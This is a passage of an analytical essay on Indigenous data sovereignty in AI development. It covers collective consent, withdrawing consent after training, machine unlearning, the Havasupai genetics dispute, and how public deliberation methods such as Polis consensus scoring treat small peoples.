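Suppose raters compare an answer that retells one of the ceremonial stories with one that politely declines. Outsiders would outnumber the four members among the raters, as they would in a vote, so the reward model would probably learn to favour retelling. To respect the people's authority, the developer would have to agree on the rule with them first and then ask raters only which answer follows it better.

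Raters also decide what counts as a good explanation of a custom. The International Brain Initiative's *Closing gaps in governance to protect Indigenous rights in AI and neuroscience* argues that data sovereignty must include the power to define meaning as well as to authorise access. It warns that without Indigenous perspectives, AI systems will end up aligned with dominant cultural assumptions. A people could let a model discuss a ceremony and still object if outsiders trained it to call the ceremony a superstition. Members' ratings of answers about their own customs are also Indigenous data under the UN's definition, so a developer would have to ask permission again before reusing them for another model.

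Testing also raises the question of who decides what counts as success. At the July panel, according to a United Nations transcript, Maren Storslett of the Sámi Parliament in Norway warned that models trained on unrepresentative data could give wrong health assessments. The Expert Mechanism notes that supermarkets' facial recognition systems have already misidentified Māori people. A system can score well on average despite such failures, because a small people contributes few of the test cases. Testing for these failures requires data about who belongs to the people, but Norway does not break down its official statistics by ethnicity, partly because it fears misuse. A developer would need the Sámi institutions' help and permission to build a proper test.

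Testing whether a model respects a restriction can itself breach that restriction. To check automatically whether a model retells a people's ceremonial stories, a developer might want a file of the stories to compare with the model's answers, even though custom forbids the developer's engineers to read them. The people could instead keep the file, run the test themselves, and report only how often the model failed.

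Te Hiku releases material under a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori idea of guardianship. Anyone who wants to use the material has to ask permission, whereas an ordinary open licence gives permission to everyone in advance. Te Hiku acts as the material's guardian and expects the benefits to return to the people it came from.

How a large developer releases a model affects whether it can act when a people withdraws its permission. If users can reach the model only through the company's own computers, the company can change the model's behaviour. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy and remove any restrictions. The United Nations article says that consent should apply to design, deployment, evaluation and revision, but a developer that has published the weights cannot promise this for revision.

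Running a model also takes energy, water and minerals, and supplying them can damage Indigenous territories, according to Ibrahim's study. Kate Finn of the Tallgrass Institute, which works with investors on Indigenous rights, told Mongabay that Indigenous peoples consistently ask that their consent be respected before data centres are built on their land. Even a company that follows every rule about Indigenous peoples' data could ignore their authority over their land.

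### Open data and material already taken

CARE is compatible with FAIR, the best-known standard for sharing scientific data, which requires data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Many researchers object that these restrictions conflict with open data, which lets others check and extend their results. But Brown and colleagues point out that FAIR does not require data to be open to everyone, only that the conditions of access be clear. A catalogue could list a recording and whom to ask about it without letting researchers download it. CARE does conflict with the common assumption among AI developers that they may train on anything they can reach.

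Te Hiku also argues in its licence that many Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open technology. If Te Hiku gave away its recordings, large companies would be best placed to turn them into products, and might then sell those products back to Māori speakers.

These replies do not cover every case. A journalist investigating how a tribal council spends its money is using data about an Indigenous people, and so is a historian disputing the council's account of the past. If the authority to control data extended to their work, leaders could use it to silence critics, including critics among their own people. A developer has good reason to treat the claim to control as strongest for restricted knowledge and for data that the people itself produced, and as much weaker for independent reporting on public events. The Expert Mechanism's remark that rights cannot apply uniformly to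 all data supports this reading.

Developers can also reply that they have already scraped most of the material, and often they don't know what it includes. Brown and colleagues report that New Zealand's universities cannot track the Māori research data in their own systems, and a company that has copied much of the internet is unlikely to know more about what it holds. Advice No. 18 is for institutions to return data they acquired in the past. But a company can return a digital file and still keep a copy, along with any model it trained on the file, so the return doesn't restore control the way returning a museum's only copy of a recording does.

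A developer can still leave the material out of the next model's training data, instruct the present model not to reproduce it and negotiate with the community to share the benefits. None of these steps undoes the original taking, but further copying can still do harm. If a few thousand people have read a restricted story on an obscure website, a model that reproduces it for anyone who asks could make the loss much worse.

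### Weak enforcement

The more serious weakness is that a company can ignore all of these rules with little consequence. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats CARE as one of many ways for communities to govern AI resources collectively. It compares these with the economist Elinor Ostrom's findings about fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities have long managed successfully. Those communities tend to have monitors who answer to the users, and penalties that rise with the seriousness of the offence, but CARE provides neither.

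Experience so far also suggests that publishing good principles does not ensure that organisations follow them. The Māori model was meant for a single country's public service, yet Te Kāhui Raraunga, a Māori data organisation, told the Expert Mechanism that use of the model remained limited, especially in government, and that outsiders still controlled much Māori data. The same study reports that some large mining companies in Russia have adopted policies in line with free, prior and informed consent although no law expressly requires it, while many small ones do not consult at all. Voluntary standards may similarly influence only the AI companies that worry most about their reputations.

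Binding law mostly covers matters peripheral to AI training. A World Intellectual Property Organization treaty adopted in 2024 requires states to make patent applicants disclose when an invention is based on genetic resources or associated traditional knowledge. This might help a people challenge a patent on a medicinal plant, but it does not require anyone to disclose the data used to train a model.

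The international discussions of 2026 have produced more proposals than rules. In February, about 60 people from 11 countries met in Texcoco, Mexico, and spent their last day drafting a statement on how to put Indigenous data sovereignty into practice in AI. Whakauae, a Māori research organisation that took part, expected the statement to appear within months (*Global Indigenous Data Sovereignty and Artificial Intelligence gathering*, 2026). At the July panel, Australia's representative said that Indigenous data sovereignty must be central to AI that respects human rights, and a Russian legal scholar proposed an international complaints procedure. A people could at least use it without first suing a foreign company.

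In September UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a research centre, held a meeting in New York about data commons that would let communities set the conditions for using their linguistic and cultural data. A six-month programme is to support five or six Indigenous-led projects. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) stresses that none of this is binding, and notes that a technology company helped convene a discussion about terms that communities should set for themselves.

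For now, a people's best leverage may be material that developers want but cannot scrape. Te Hiku can set conditions because it holds recordings that others lack and has the skill to use them itself. Few peoples are in that position. Control over data is less useful to a people that cannot afford to use it. The head of the Sámi AI Lab in Norway told Mongabay that Sámi developers were keen to build models suited to Sámi needs, but there was no money to hire them.

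### Many peoples, many rules

Indigenous peoples govern their data in different ways, so a single company policy on "Indigenous data" may not suit them all. Brown and colleagues list separate frameworks from Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander, Pacific, First Nations, Sámi and Métis organisations, and add that individual iwi and hapū have their own ways of exercising data sovereignty. The Expert Mechanism criticises population studies in British Columbia for ignoring differences between and within First Nations, Inuit and Métis communities. A single AI policy could repeat this mistake, for example by forbidding a model to tell stories that one people wants as many outsiders as possible to hear.

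Members of the same people disagree too. Craig wants Māori data to stay in Māori hands and warns against giving them to technology companies that do not care about Māori. At New Zealand's national kapa haka festival in 2025, the group Angitū performed a haka about AI. Its leader warned about AI's dangers, especially for children, but according to Sapignoli and Hudson, the group had composed part of the haka with ChatGPT and then refined it. Neither Craig nor the group alone can settle Māori policy on AI.

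CARE is general enough to apply to all these peoples, so it does not specify what any one of them wants. A developer can learn from the principles that the people in the stories case has the authority to refuse, but it still has to find out that people's own rules and who is entitled to speak for it.

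## Establishing who may consent for a group

Governments and companies have had to seek free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) from Indigenous peoples mostly for mines, dams and relocations. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples' *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018) treats FPIC as a safeguard for collective rights, so individual members cannot exercise it. In the stories case, if custom requires the council to decide together, separate signatures from all four members would not count as the people's consent.

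The Expert Mechanism describes a sliding scale on which a people's say grows with the seriousness of the effect, and consent becomes necessary when the effect on its life or land is likely to be significant and direct. Assessing the effect starts with the people's own view of it. The Expert Mechanism also cites a standard of the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector lender, on the commercial use of a people's cultural heritage, including its knowledge. That standard clearly covers a commercial model that retells ceremonial stories, but not a model that quotes a council's press release.

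### What each word requires when later uses are unknown

*Free* means that nobody obtains the agreement by intimidation, manipulation or harassment. The people also chooses its own representatives, helps to design the consultation and may withdraw from it. AI developers can pressure a people without threatening anyone. If a company has already scraped the stories and offers the council a share of the income, the council may sign because it expects the company to use them anyway. Similarly, Canadian First Nations signed agreements covering 198 mining projects between 1975 and 2015, but according to the Expert Mechanism, they did not want some of these projects and believed they could not stop them. To make the council's choice free, the developer would have to stop using the stories before negotiations began and promise not to resume if the council refused.

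*Prior* means before any decision that lets the project go ahead, and preferably while the developer is still designing it. Building a model involves several such decisions, including whether to copy the material, train on it and release the result. A company that first asks a week before release is too late to get prior consent for copying and training. The group also needs enough time to understand the proposal and decide in its own way, which may take longer than the company's release schedule allows.

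The requirement that consent be *informed* is the hardest to meet for AI. The Expert Mechanism wants a people to know a project's size, pace, scope and reversibility, the reasons for it and all the harm it could do. A mining company can draw a map of the pit, but the developer of a general language model cannot list what millions of users will ask it or what other companies will build on it.

Some researchers ask for broad consent to "future research" to cover unknown uses. *Seeking consent for research with indigenous communities*, a systematic review of 38 sets of guidelines, found that some recommend this approach, which leaves researchers to interpret what the community agreed to. The Expert Mechanism rejects it because a general statement of consent fails the standard if it does not expressly acknowledge a project's different phases and whole scope.

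A developer can instead ask for consent only to the uses it can describe, such as transcribing a radio station's archive, treat every other use as refused, and ask again when it wants more. This suits a speech recogniser better than a general model, whose appeal is that people will find uses nobody listed. A council that wants its language in every chatbot might reasonably accept an open-ended risk, but it should know that the risk is open-ended and that training is hard to undo, and the agreement should include both points.

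*Consent* must be explicit, and saying yes to a plan that someone else has already settled is not enough. The Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus told the UN panel in July 2026 that clicking a box cannot count as consent, because many people in its communities may not have read or understood the terms. When a member accepts a website's terms to upload a recording, her agreement covers her own account but does not give her people's permission to train a model.

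### From first contact to a signed agreement

The developer in the stories case would begin by finding out whose stories they are. If neighbouring peoples share a ceremony, the developer needs agreement from more than one of them. Some peoples live in voluntary isolation, and the Expert Mechanism advises outsiders to treat their avoidance of contact as a possible refusal. A developer that holds recordings of such a people has nobody it may properly approach for consent, so it should leave the recordings out.

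Whoever seeks consent must next find the body that the people's own rules authorise to give it. Many peoples have made this easier by writing consultation protocols, which set out whom to ask, when and how. Brazilian authorities have used the protocol of the Wajãpi, an Amazonian people, when planning to expand a settlement beside Wajãpi land. The Cherokee Nation in the United States has its own research review board. In one drug-prevention trial there, according to *Culturally Responsive Opioid and Other Drug Prevention for American Indian/Alaska Native People*, the university partner and the sponsor must ask the Nation's permission before looking at the data.

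The two sides then agree on the process before discussing the substance. The Expert Mechanism encourages peoples to say at the start how they will decide and what level of support counts as consent. In the stories case, if a simple majority of the three-member council is enough, two people can bind all four members. The council's votes on the two conditions can also conflict with its vote on the permission, so it should decide for itself which to vote on, and the developer should know its choice before anyone votes.

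Disclosure should include a demonstration. The developer could let the council question the model about a story that anyone may hear, so its members can see how the model shortens it, mixes it with other peoples' stories or invents an ending. The council will probably also need a technical adviser. The Expert Mechanism recommends funding for independent advice, and a developer that pays for an adviser should let the people choose the adviser.

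The council may then refuse, refuse for now because the process was poor, or propose something else, such as letting the model explain that the stories exist and whom to ask about them. The Expert Mechanism dislikes calling a refusal a "veto" because it thinks the word distracts from the purpose of FPIC, but it expects a refusal to persuade the other side not to go ahead. Anyone who proceeds regardless enters what it calls a legal grey area. Courts sometimes let governments override a people's refusal. In *Tsilhqot'in Nation* (2014), a land case, Canada's Supreme Court held that a government doing so must have consulted properly, must pursue a compelling public objective by proportionate means, and must not deprive future generations of the benefit of the land. A company that wants a more entertaining chatbot would struggle to show a compelling public objective. James Anaya, a former UN Special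 Rapporteur on Indigenous peoples' rights, has written that merely commercial purposes are not a valid public objective.

If the council agrees, the parties usually record the terms in writing, though a people may have its own way of recording agreements. The record should include the result and any disagreements or conditions. For an AI model, it needs to state which recordings the developer may use and in which models, what those models may do with them, whether the developer may publish the weights, and who will settle disputes. These conditions are easily lost as files pass between companies. *A workshop considering genetic research and data collection* (Beans, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants recommended attaching a record of genetic data's origin and permitted uses to the data themselves.

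Consent also has to be renewable. A fixed renewal date is simple, but the terms can become outdated before it arrives. The agreement could require a new decision whenever the developer trains a new model, sells the data or adds an ability the group has not considered, such as imitating voices.

### Withdrawing consent after training

In a business guide cited by the Expert Mechanism, the UN Global Compact accepts that Indigenous peoples may revoke consent in some circumstances. For stored data, revoking consent mostly means having the data deleted. *IKTRACE* (2026) reports that the Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which documents a family of North American languages, once demanded that AI repositories delete data improperly extracted from it. Deleting a file prevents new downloads from that repository but does not change models already trained on the file.

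Training has spread the story's influence across the model's weights, so no single file in the model contains it. The model may also have learned the plot from outsiders' summaries, so removing the influence of the original recording might not stop it from reproducing the story.

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. Exact methods produce the kind of model the developer would have had without the data. The obvious method is to retrain from the beginning, which is very expensive for a large model. A cheaper method is to divide the data into parts, for example 20, train a separate model on each and combine their answers. If the withdrawn stories are all in one part, the developer retrains only one of the 20 models. But a language model trained on a twentieth of the data performs much worse, so this is rarely practical for a general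 chatbot.

Approximate methods adjust the finished model instead, for example by training it to make the unwanted text less likely while keeping its other answers the same. They require far less computation and can stop a model from reproducing a passage on request. But in tests in 2024 and 2025, researchers often recovered supposedly removed material by briefly training the model on related text or by storing its weights less precisely. The methods had apparently suppressed much of the material without removing it. They can also damage related knowledge, so trying to remove a people's ceremonial stories might make the model worse at that people's language.

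How much this matters depends on who holds the weights. A developer can combine approximate unlearning with a filter on the model's answers, and users will seldom see the stories, but it cannot impose either measure on weights it has already published. It should therefore promise only what it can deliver, such as deleting its copies, blocking retellings within a week, leaving the stories out of all new training and retiring the existing model within a year. The withdrawal would then be nearly complete after a year, if the developer did not train the next model on the old one's answers.

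Withdrawal is easier to honor if developers plan for it before training. A developer can keep a group's recordings out of the general model and use them only to train a small add-on, which it deletes if the group withdraws consent. Developers can also delay release until the terms are settled. *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* (2024) describes a practice of "containment", in which researchers don't share data or models, even with other AI researchers, until they have explained the shortcomings to the communities and established rules for controlling the data.

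### The dispute over group consent in genetics

Geneticists faced these problems decades before AI developers did. In 1989 members of the Havasupai, a people who live in the Grand Canyon, asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, why diabetes was increasing among them. Martin brought in the geneticist Therese Markow, and between 1990 and 1994 the project collected blood from about 400 members. According to *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* (AI/AN stands for American Indian and Alaska Native), the donors all signed a form that allowed research on "behavioral/medical disorders", but believed the research would concern only diabetes.

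The researchers did not find the genetic link they were looking for, but later studies used the samples to investigate schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's migrations. Carletta Tilousi, a Havasupai woman, learned of this at a dissertation presentation in 2003, and the tribe sued in 2004. *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans* notes that the university's ethics board had approved research on schizophrenia as well as diabetes, but the participants said that nobody had made this clear to them and that they would have refused because of the stigma of mental illness. In an April 2010 settlement, the tribe received money and got the samples back. No court decided whether the consent form covered the later studies.

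The case shows why individual signatures are not enough. A study of inbreeding or migration makes claims about every Havasupai, including those who gave no blood. Removing donors' names would not have helped because, as *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* argues, a group can be stigmatized whenever its own name stays attached to the samples. But the form's scope mattered at least as much as who signed it, since a council that signed the same vague form would have permitted just as much.

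Some peoples responded by taking control of research. The Havasupai issued a moratorium on biomedical research in their territory. *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty* reports that the Navajo Nation's research code requires a board to approve each proposal and researchers to accept the jurisdiction of the Navajo civil courts. Few AI companies have accepted anything like this jurisdiction requirement.

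In 2010 geneticists published the genomes of four San men from Namibia. The men had agreed, but San leaders complained that the researchers had not approached them and that the publication contained insulting material about their people. After this dispute, the San of southern Africa wrote a code of research ethics, which their representatives launched in South Africa in 2017. In it, the San ask researchers for respect, honesty, justice and fairness, care, and proper process, which includes submitting proposals to the San Council. The code is not a law, but the San can refuse to work again with researchers who break it. This threat would matter less to a company that has already scraped the data it wants than to a geneticist who needs new samples.

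Protections for Indigenous peoples do not suit every kind of group, so the bioethicists Charles Weijer and Ezekiel Emanuel worked out which protections suit which communities. According to a summary of the project on Grantome, a database of research grants, 17 declarations together contain 23 protections, all appropriate to Aboriginal communities but not necessarily to others. The project's method is to identify the characteristics a community needs for each protection to work, then see which of seven types of community have them (NIH, 2000). Community consent, for instance, requires somebody with the authority to give it. A people with a council has such a body, but patients with a certain disease usually do not. Researchers can still consult those patients and tell them the results.

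Juengst (1998), in *Groups as Gatekeepers to Genomic Research*, objected that the groups geneticists study are seldom the groups that can consent. Population geneticists study demes, or breeding populations, whose boundaries nobody knows before the research begins. Demes have no councils and, in Juengst's view, no moral standing. Researchers could ask a tribe or nation for consent instead, but this would tie the findings to that group and expose it to risks that its approval could not prevent. Juengst concluded that individuals might have to protect the groups they care about, and that scientists should warn them that they may need to.

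Part of this objection applies to AI. A model trained on recordings from three villages may affect everyone who speaks the language, and no village council can consent for speakers elsewhere. The objection has less force against a people's control of its own ceremonies, because the social group that would be harmed is the one whose rules restrict the stories. A people's permission can also be useful even if it cannot prevent every harm. A refusal by the Havasupai would at least have kept their samples out of the schizophrenia research.

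### When it is unclear who speaks for the people

Sometimes two bodies claim authority to consent for the same people. During the dispute over the Coastal GasLink pipeline in British Columbia, elected councils signed agreements with the company while Wet'suwet'en hereditary chiefs refused to let the pipeline cross their territory. An AI developer facing such a dispute will be tempted to deal with whichever body says yes. The Expert Mechanism advises that the people should resolve such tensions through its own institutions, so the developer should wait. Waiting could let any faction block a project indefinitely, but the developer can meanwhile use whatever both bodies accept. It also needs to treat critics as a rival authority only if the people's rules give them a role in the decision.

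In other places the state has chosen the leaders or destroyed the institutions that used to choose them. An official register is therefore weak evidence of who represents a people. But a body created by a state may still be legitimate. Norwegian law established the Sámi Parliament, for example, and Sámi voters elect it. Better evidence comes from asking members how their leaders take office, who can remove them and whether people follow their decisions. Where a state has damaged a people's institutions, the Expert Mechanism says the people may need help to rebuild them, which can take much longer than building a model.

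Often, most of a group's members live away from its land. Beans and colleagues report that about 71 per cent of tribal citizens in the United States live outside tribal lands, partly because federal policies moved them to cities. It is unclear who should approve research on citizens who live there. Some researchers recruit in cities and so avoid tribal review, even though a few participants can reveal information about the whole group. One workshop participant suggested that tribal councils take an official position on each study and send it to their urban members, who would then decide for themselves. This suits a blood sample, which is partly a person's own, better than a restricted ceremony, which belongs to the people wherever a member lives. The workshop's 36 participants mostly had professional experience in the field, so their views are not evidence of what urban members in general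 want.

A people's own rules may also exclude women or a minority. This creates a conflict within FPIC, because the Expert Mechanism wants peoples to choose representatives by their own customs but also wants women, young people and people with disabilities to be represented. It adds in its 2025 study that women often hold knowledge that passes between generations, so an all-male council may be licensing knowledge that women hold. The developer can ask whose knowledge it is, meet women separately if they wish, and record their objections with the decision.

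The developer should not go ahead if either the council or the women who keep the stories refuse. If the women's consent could override the council's refusal, outsiders could defeat any refusal by finding a group that the council had neglected. This rule can hurt excluded members, who may be the ones who most want a new tool, such as a health service in their own language. But the developer can often build such a service without the restricted material, and the council's control over ceremonies gives it no right to stop women from using the service.

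A member might also share material that the group restricts. In some contexts, Māori data sovereignty principles put collective rights above those of individuals, as Kukutai (2023) explains in *Indigenous data sovereignty*. A developer that finds a restricted ceremony on a member's website should therefore leave it out of training, even if the member invites everyone to use it. Her account of her childhood is hers to share, and the developer can use it after removing any part of the ceremony. The same applies to evidence a member publishes that a leader has stolen money or abused someone.

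Groups without a governing body cannot give collective consent. In 2019 geneticists published a large study of same-sex sexual behaviour, using data from people who had individually agreed to broad research. Gay and bisexual people had a stake in how others would use the findings, but no council could have approved or refused the study on their behalf. In such cases, researchers can consult several organisations and publish any objections.

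### Three rules compared

When someone offers a contribution, such as a storyteller offering to record a restricted story, a developer could require consent from both the group and the contributor. It could instead accept the contribution unless the group objects, which gives the group a veto. Or it could consult the group and then make its own decision.

| Council | Storyteller | Both consents | Group veto | Consultation only |
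|---|---|---|---|---|
| agrees | agrees | use | use | developer decides |
| refuses | agrees | do not use | do not use | developer decides |
| does not reply | agrees | do not use | use | developer decides |
| agrees | refuses | do not use | do not use | do not use |

Requiring consent from both the group and its individual members keeps members from deciding for the group and leaders from deciding for members. Medical researchers reached a similar position for trials that assign whole villages or hospital wards to a treatment. *The Ottawa Statement* says that when a trial may substantially affect a group's interests, researchers should seek permission from a body with legitimate authority. That body may not consent for individuals, who can usually decide for themselves. Ugandan researchers interviewed for *Community engagement in genetics and genomics research* thought that the community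 should accept a study before anyone approaches individuals. That order respects the community, but a villager may find it hard to refuse once her elders have agreed.

Not everyone agrees with this rule. *Ask the people* reports that workshops on guidelines for genomic research with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples could not settle whether to expect collective or individual consent. Requiring both is also slow, and it can fail even when the paperwork looks perfect. The clearest sign of failure is a signature from a body that the members do not recognise. Other signs are that a council learned of the project after training had begun, or that the storytellers all signed on the same afternoon in front of the chief.

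A group veto is quicker and suits material that members normally share freely, but it treats silence as permission. A council that received 40 requests a year and needed three days for each would spend 120 days on them, and some would go unanswered. If a developer has sent many notices and received hardly any replies, the veto is probably not working. A veto is fairest when the group itself has agreed in advance that silence may count as consent.

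Of the three, only consultation is available to a group with no governing body. *What is the role and authority of gatekeepers in cluster randomized trials* recommends it where group permission does not apply. It also suits journalism and history, which a council should not be able to stop. For a people that can decide for itself, however, consultation is not enough. In a case about a Sámi reindeer herder, Norway's Supreme Court cited the Sámi Parliament's participation as support for a law to which the Parliament had not consented. The Expert Mechanism worries that such rulings will discourage Indigenous peoples from taking part at all. When consultation fails, the developer has typically held many meetings without changing its plan.

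For restricted stories that belong to an organised people, the developer should require consent from both the council and the storyteller. The council voted two to one against allowing the story, so the model should not retell it, even if a storyteller offers a recording. If the developer only had to consult the council, it could hear the objection and still allow the retelling because the total gain to outsiders is larger.

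## Public deliberations about AI values, and whom they counted

Since late 2022, AI companies and research groups have asked thousands of people how AI systems should behave, and have tested software that helps strangers agree. A developer deciding what to do about the ceremonial stories could copy any of these exercises. Developers have since replaced the models used in the four best-known exercises from before 2025, but newer exercises rely on many of the same methods. One of these methods, group-aware consensus, is meant to protect minorities.

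### Voting on a chatbot's rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, let members of the public write a constitution for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that they recruited 1,002 US adults to match the adult population by age, gender, income and region. They could not match it by race because they depended on a survey company's demographic data. They also turned away anyone who had not recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family.

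The participants used Polis, a website where people agree, disagree or pass on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start the voting, and participants contributed 1,127 more. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything a constitution could not achieve, leaving 275. They kept the statements with the broadest support across groups of like-minded voters, stopping at 95 distinct ideas to match the number in Anthropic's own constitution for Claude. They then merged similar statements into 75 principles, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful."

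They then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and raters found them about equally helpful. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions the researchers tested, including disability. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from the exercise to Claude 3's constitution, which it has since replaced.

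The public's constitution gave little protection to cultural groups. Anthropic's own list had four principles against harming or offending people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures. The researchers offered participants a similar statement about respecting non-Western perspectives, but none of the public's 75 principles mentions those perspectives. Two other starting statements, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare, were also left out because the opinion groups disagreed about them. Neither would have protected the stories anyway, and the first could have been a reason to publish a small people's ceremonies, since "the common good" here means the good of everybody.

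Future people benefit from one principle, which steers the model away from threatening or eradicating humanity. It protects their chance of existing but does not cover the kind of world they inherit.

### How group-aware consensus works

Polis sorts voters into groups by placing people who voted alike close together on a two-dimensional map and looking for clusters. In Anthropic's exercise it found two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. Polis then calculates a group-aware consensus score for each statement by estimating how likely a member of each group is to agree with it and multiplying the estimates.

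Group-aware consensus multiplies the groups' acceptance rates, which penalises a statement that one group dislikes. Suppose one group has 700 people and another has 300. A statement accepted by 90 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second has 660 supporters, while one accepted by 60 per cent of each group has 600. A plain vote favours the first statement, but group-aware consensus favours the second, because 0.6 × 0.6 is 0.36 and 0.9 × 0.1 is 0.09.

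Polis does not use the raw percentages, which can be misleading when few people have voted. It estimates each group's rate of agreement as

(agree + 1) / (voters + 2),

where "voters" are the people in the group who voted on that statement. If one person votes and agrees, the estimate is 2/3 instead of 1. This adjustment is called smoothing.

In the stories case, suppose everyone votes and Polis puts the four members in one group and the 996 outsiders in the other. The members all oppose letting the model retell ceremonial stories in general, and the outsiders all favour it. Someone also proposes a compromise in which the model tells users that the stories exist and whom to ask about them.

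| Proposal | Members who agree | Outsiders who agree | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0 of 4 | 996 of 996 | 1/6 × 997/998 | 0.17 |
| Refuse | 4 of 4 | 0 of 996 | 5/6 × 1/998 | 0.001 |
| Compromise | 3 of 4 | 697 of 996 | 4/6 × 698/998 | 0.47 |

As the method's designers intended, the compromise comes first, although it would lose to "allow" by a wide margin in a plain vote. But "allow" scores about 200 times as much as "refuse", even though each has one group unanimously against it, because the smoothing treats four votes against an option as weaker evidence than 996. This makes sense if the four are a sample from a larger group whose views the developer wants to estimate, but here they are all the members of their people.

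Even a high score may not be enough for a statement to enter the constitution. The cut-off in Anthropic's exercise was 0.723, which the compromise would have missed. Any statement that one of the four members opposed would also have missed it, because its score could be no higher than 4/6, or about 0.67. Each member could therefore veto a statement, but the veto would only keep that statement out of the constitution. A rule protecting the stories would need support from all four members and about 87 per cent of the outsiders. If no proposal about the stories reached the cut-off, the constitution would not mention them, and the model would follow its other principles. One of the public's principles was to be as helpful to the user as possible, so the model would probably retell the stories.

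### When the software does not find the group

Polis may not put the four people in a group of their own, because it clusters participants by their votes on all the statements, and most statements about chatbots concern matters such as accuracy and good manners. If the four are as divided as everyone else on these, Polis might put two of them in each of two groups of 500. Both groups would then favour "allow" by 498 votes to 2, and the score for "allow" would rise from 0.17 to (499/502)², or 0.99.

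A developer could avoid this by entering the members as a group by hand, but it would then have to decide which groups to recognise and who belongs to them. Polis is attractive partly because it seems to spare developers that decision. Missing votes would also be a problem, since hardly anyone votes on every statement. Anthropic's participants cast 38,252 votes on 275 statements, an average of at most about 139 each. If four of the 1,002 participants had belonged to the people in the stories case, they would have cast an average of about half a vote per statement between them. When nobody in a group votes on a statement, the smoothed estimate for that group is 1/2. "Allow" would then score 0.5, three times as much as it does when all four members see the statement and reject it.

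Huang and colleagues present group-aware consensus as a protection against the tyranny of the majority, but *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes their process as a kind of majority rule. Both descriptions are partly right. The score protects a minority that is large and votes differently from everyone else on many questions, as political minorities often do, but not a people that disagrees with its neighbours about one ceremony. Huang and colleagues also chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, partly for privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for anyone. These are good reasons, but without that breakdown their analysis cannot show whether an ethnic minority objected to a principle that passed.

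### How many members a sample contains

So far, all four members have been among the voters. But most exercises invite only a sample of the public, which may include no one from a small people. If that people makes up 0.4 per cent of the population, a random sample of 1,000 contains four of its members on average and has about a 2 per cent chance (0.996^1,000) of containing none. With a sample of 500, the average falls to two and the chance of none rises to 13 per cent.

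Many peoples make up a very small share of the public that a global product affects. A people of 10,000 is about one in 800,000 of the world's population. If a company drew 1,000 people at random from the whole world, it would have about a one in 800 chance of including even one member of that people.

Researchers can recruit extra members of a small group to learn more about what its members think. They usually then reduce the weight of the extra answers so that the group counts in proportion to its size, which means a group that makes up 0.4 per cent of the population still counts for 0.4 per cent of the total.

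Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, examine a 2023 programme in which OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of governing AI. OpenAI required every trial to involve at least 500 people, and most teams used a representative sample and some variation on Polis. Moats and Ganguly conclude that the experience of small, marginal groups remains marginal in such exercises, because larger blocs outvote them or the organisers have already assumed what they care about. One team did seek out people with disabilities and people from the Global South, and another worked with African artists on an image generator that would credit and pay them.

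As an alternative, Moats and Ganguly suggest that communities could own their data and adapt smaller models to their own needs, and they mention Indigenous trusts as one way to organise this. This would suit a people that wants its own AI tool, but it would not stop a large developer's general model from retelling that people's stories.

### Asking for reasons

Votes show whether people accept a statement but not why. The Meaning Alignment Institute, another of OpenAI's ten teams, therefore had a chatbot interview people about their reasons, in a process called Moral Graph Elicitation. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* reports a trial with 500 Americans, selected to match the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. The first came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, the second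 from the parent of a boy who refused to do his homework, and the third from someone asking what weapons the January 6 rioters had used. The GPT-4 chatbot asked what an AI system should pay attention to in its answer and summarised each person's value on a card.

GPT-4 then wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether the characters had become wiser. When most participants thought so, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method Google developed for ranking web pages. It gives a value a high score if arrows lead to it from other values with high scores. If some people think B is wiser than A and others think C is wiser than B, both judgements raise C's score.

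This may help a small group with relevant experience. In about 60 of the conversations, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The value they expressed most often, "informed autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as the researchers added more people's judgements, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. Only about 13 of those conversations produced that value, so the evidence is thin, but it suggests that people can recognise good reasons even when few others give them.

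In the stories case, outsiders who read a member's reasons might decide that restraint is wiser than curiosity. But the people claims authority over its ceremonies whether or not outsiders find its reasons wise. The researchers accept that their method cannot settle conflicts over power, where one side can win only if the other loses. They suggest using separate models or a vote in such cases, but a vote would leave the four members in the same position as before. The trial also gave GPT-4 considerable influence, because a persuasive story could make either value look wiser. About 89 per cent of participants thought the graph placed their own value fairly. The researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph when they published.

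### Starting from communities

For *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) recruited people by community rather than seeking a cross-section of the public. They held eight online focus groups, with 44 people in total, between December 2022 and March 2023. Each group came from one of four communities in the United States: women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Members of an ethnic minority could therefore discuss a chatbot's remark about their community without being outnumbered.

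The participants rated and discussed chatbot answers that might be offensive. The researchers generated these answers from themes that experts on hate speech had suggested. Before preparing each community's second focus group, they asked the first which themes were missing. Participants did not have to agree with one another. The researchers turned the participants' comments into 38 rules, and an expert on each community checked that the rules reflected what people had said.

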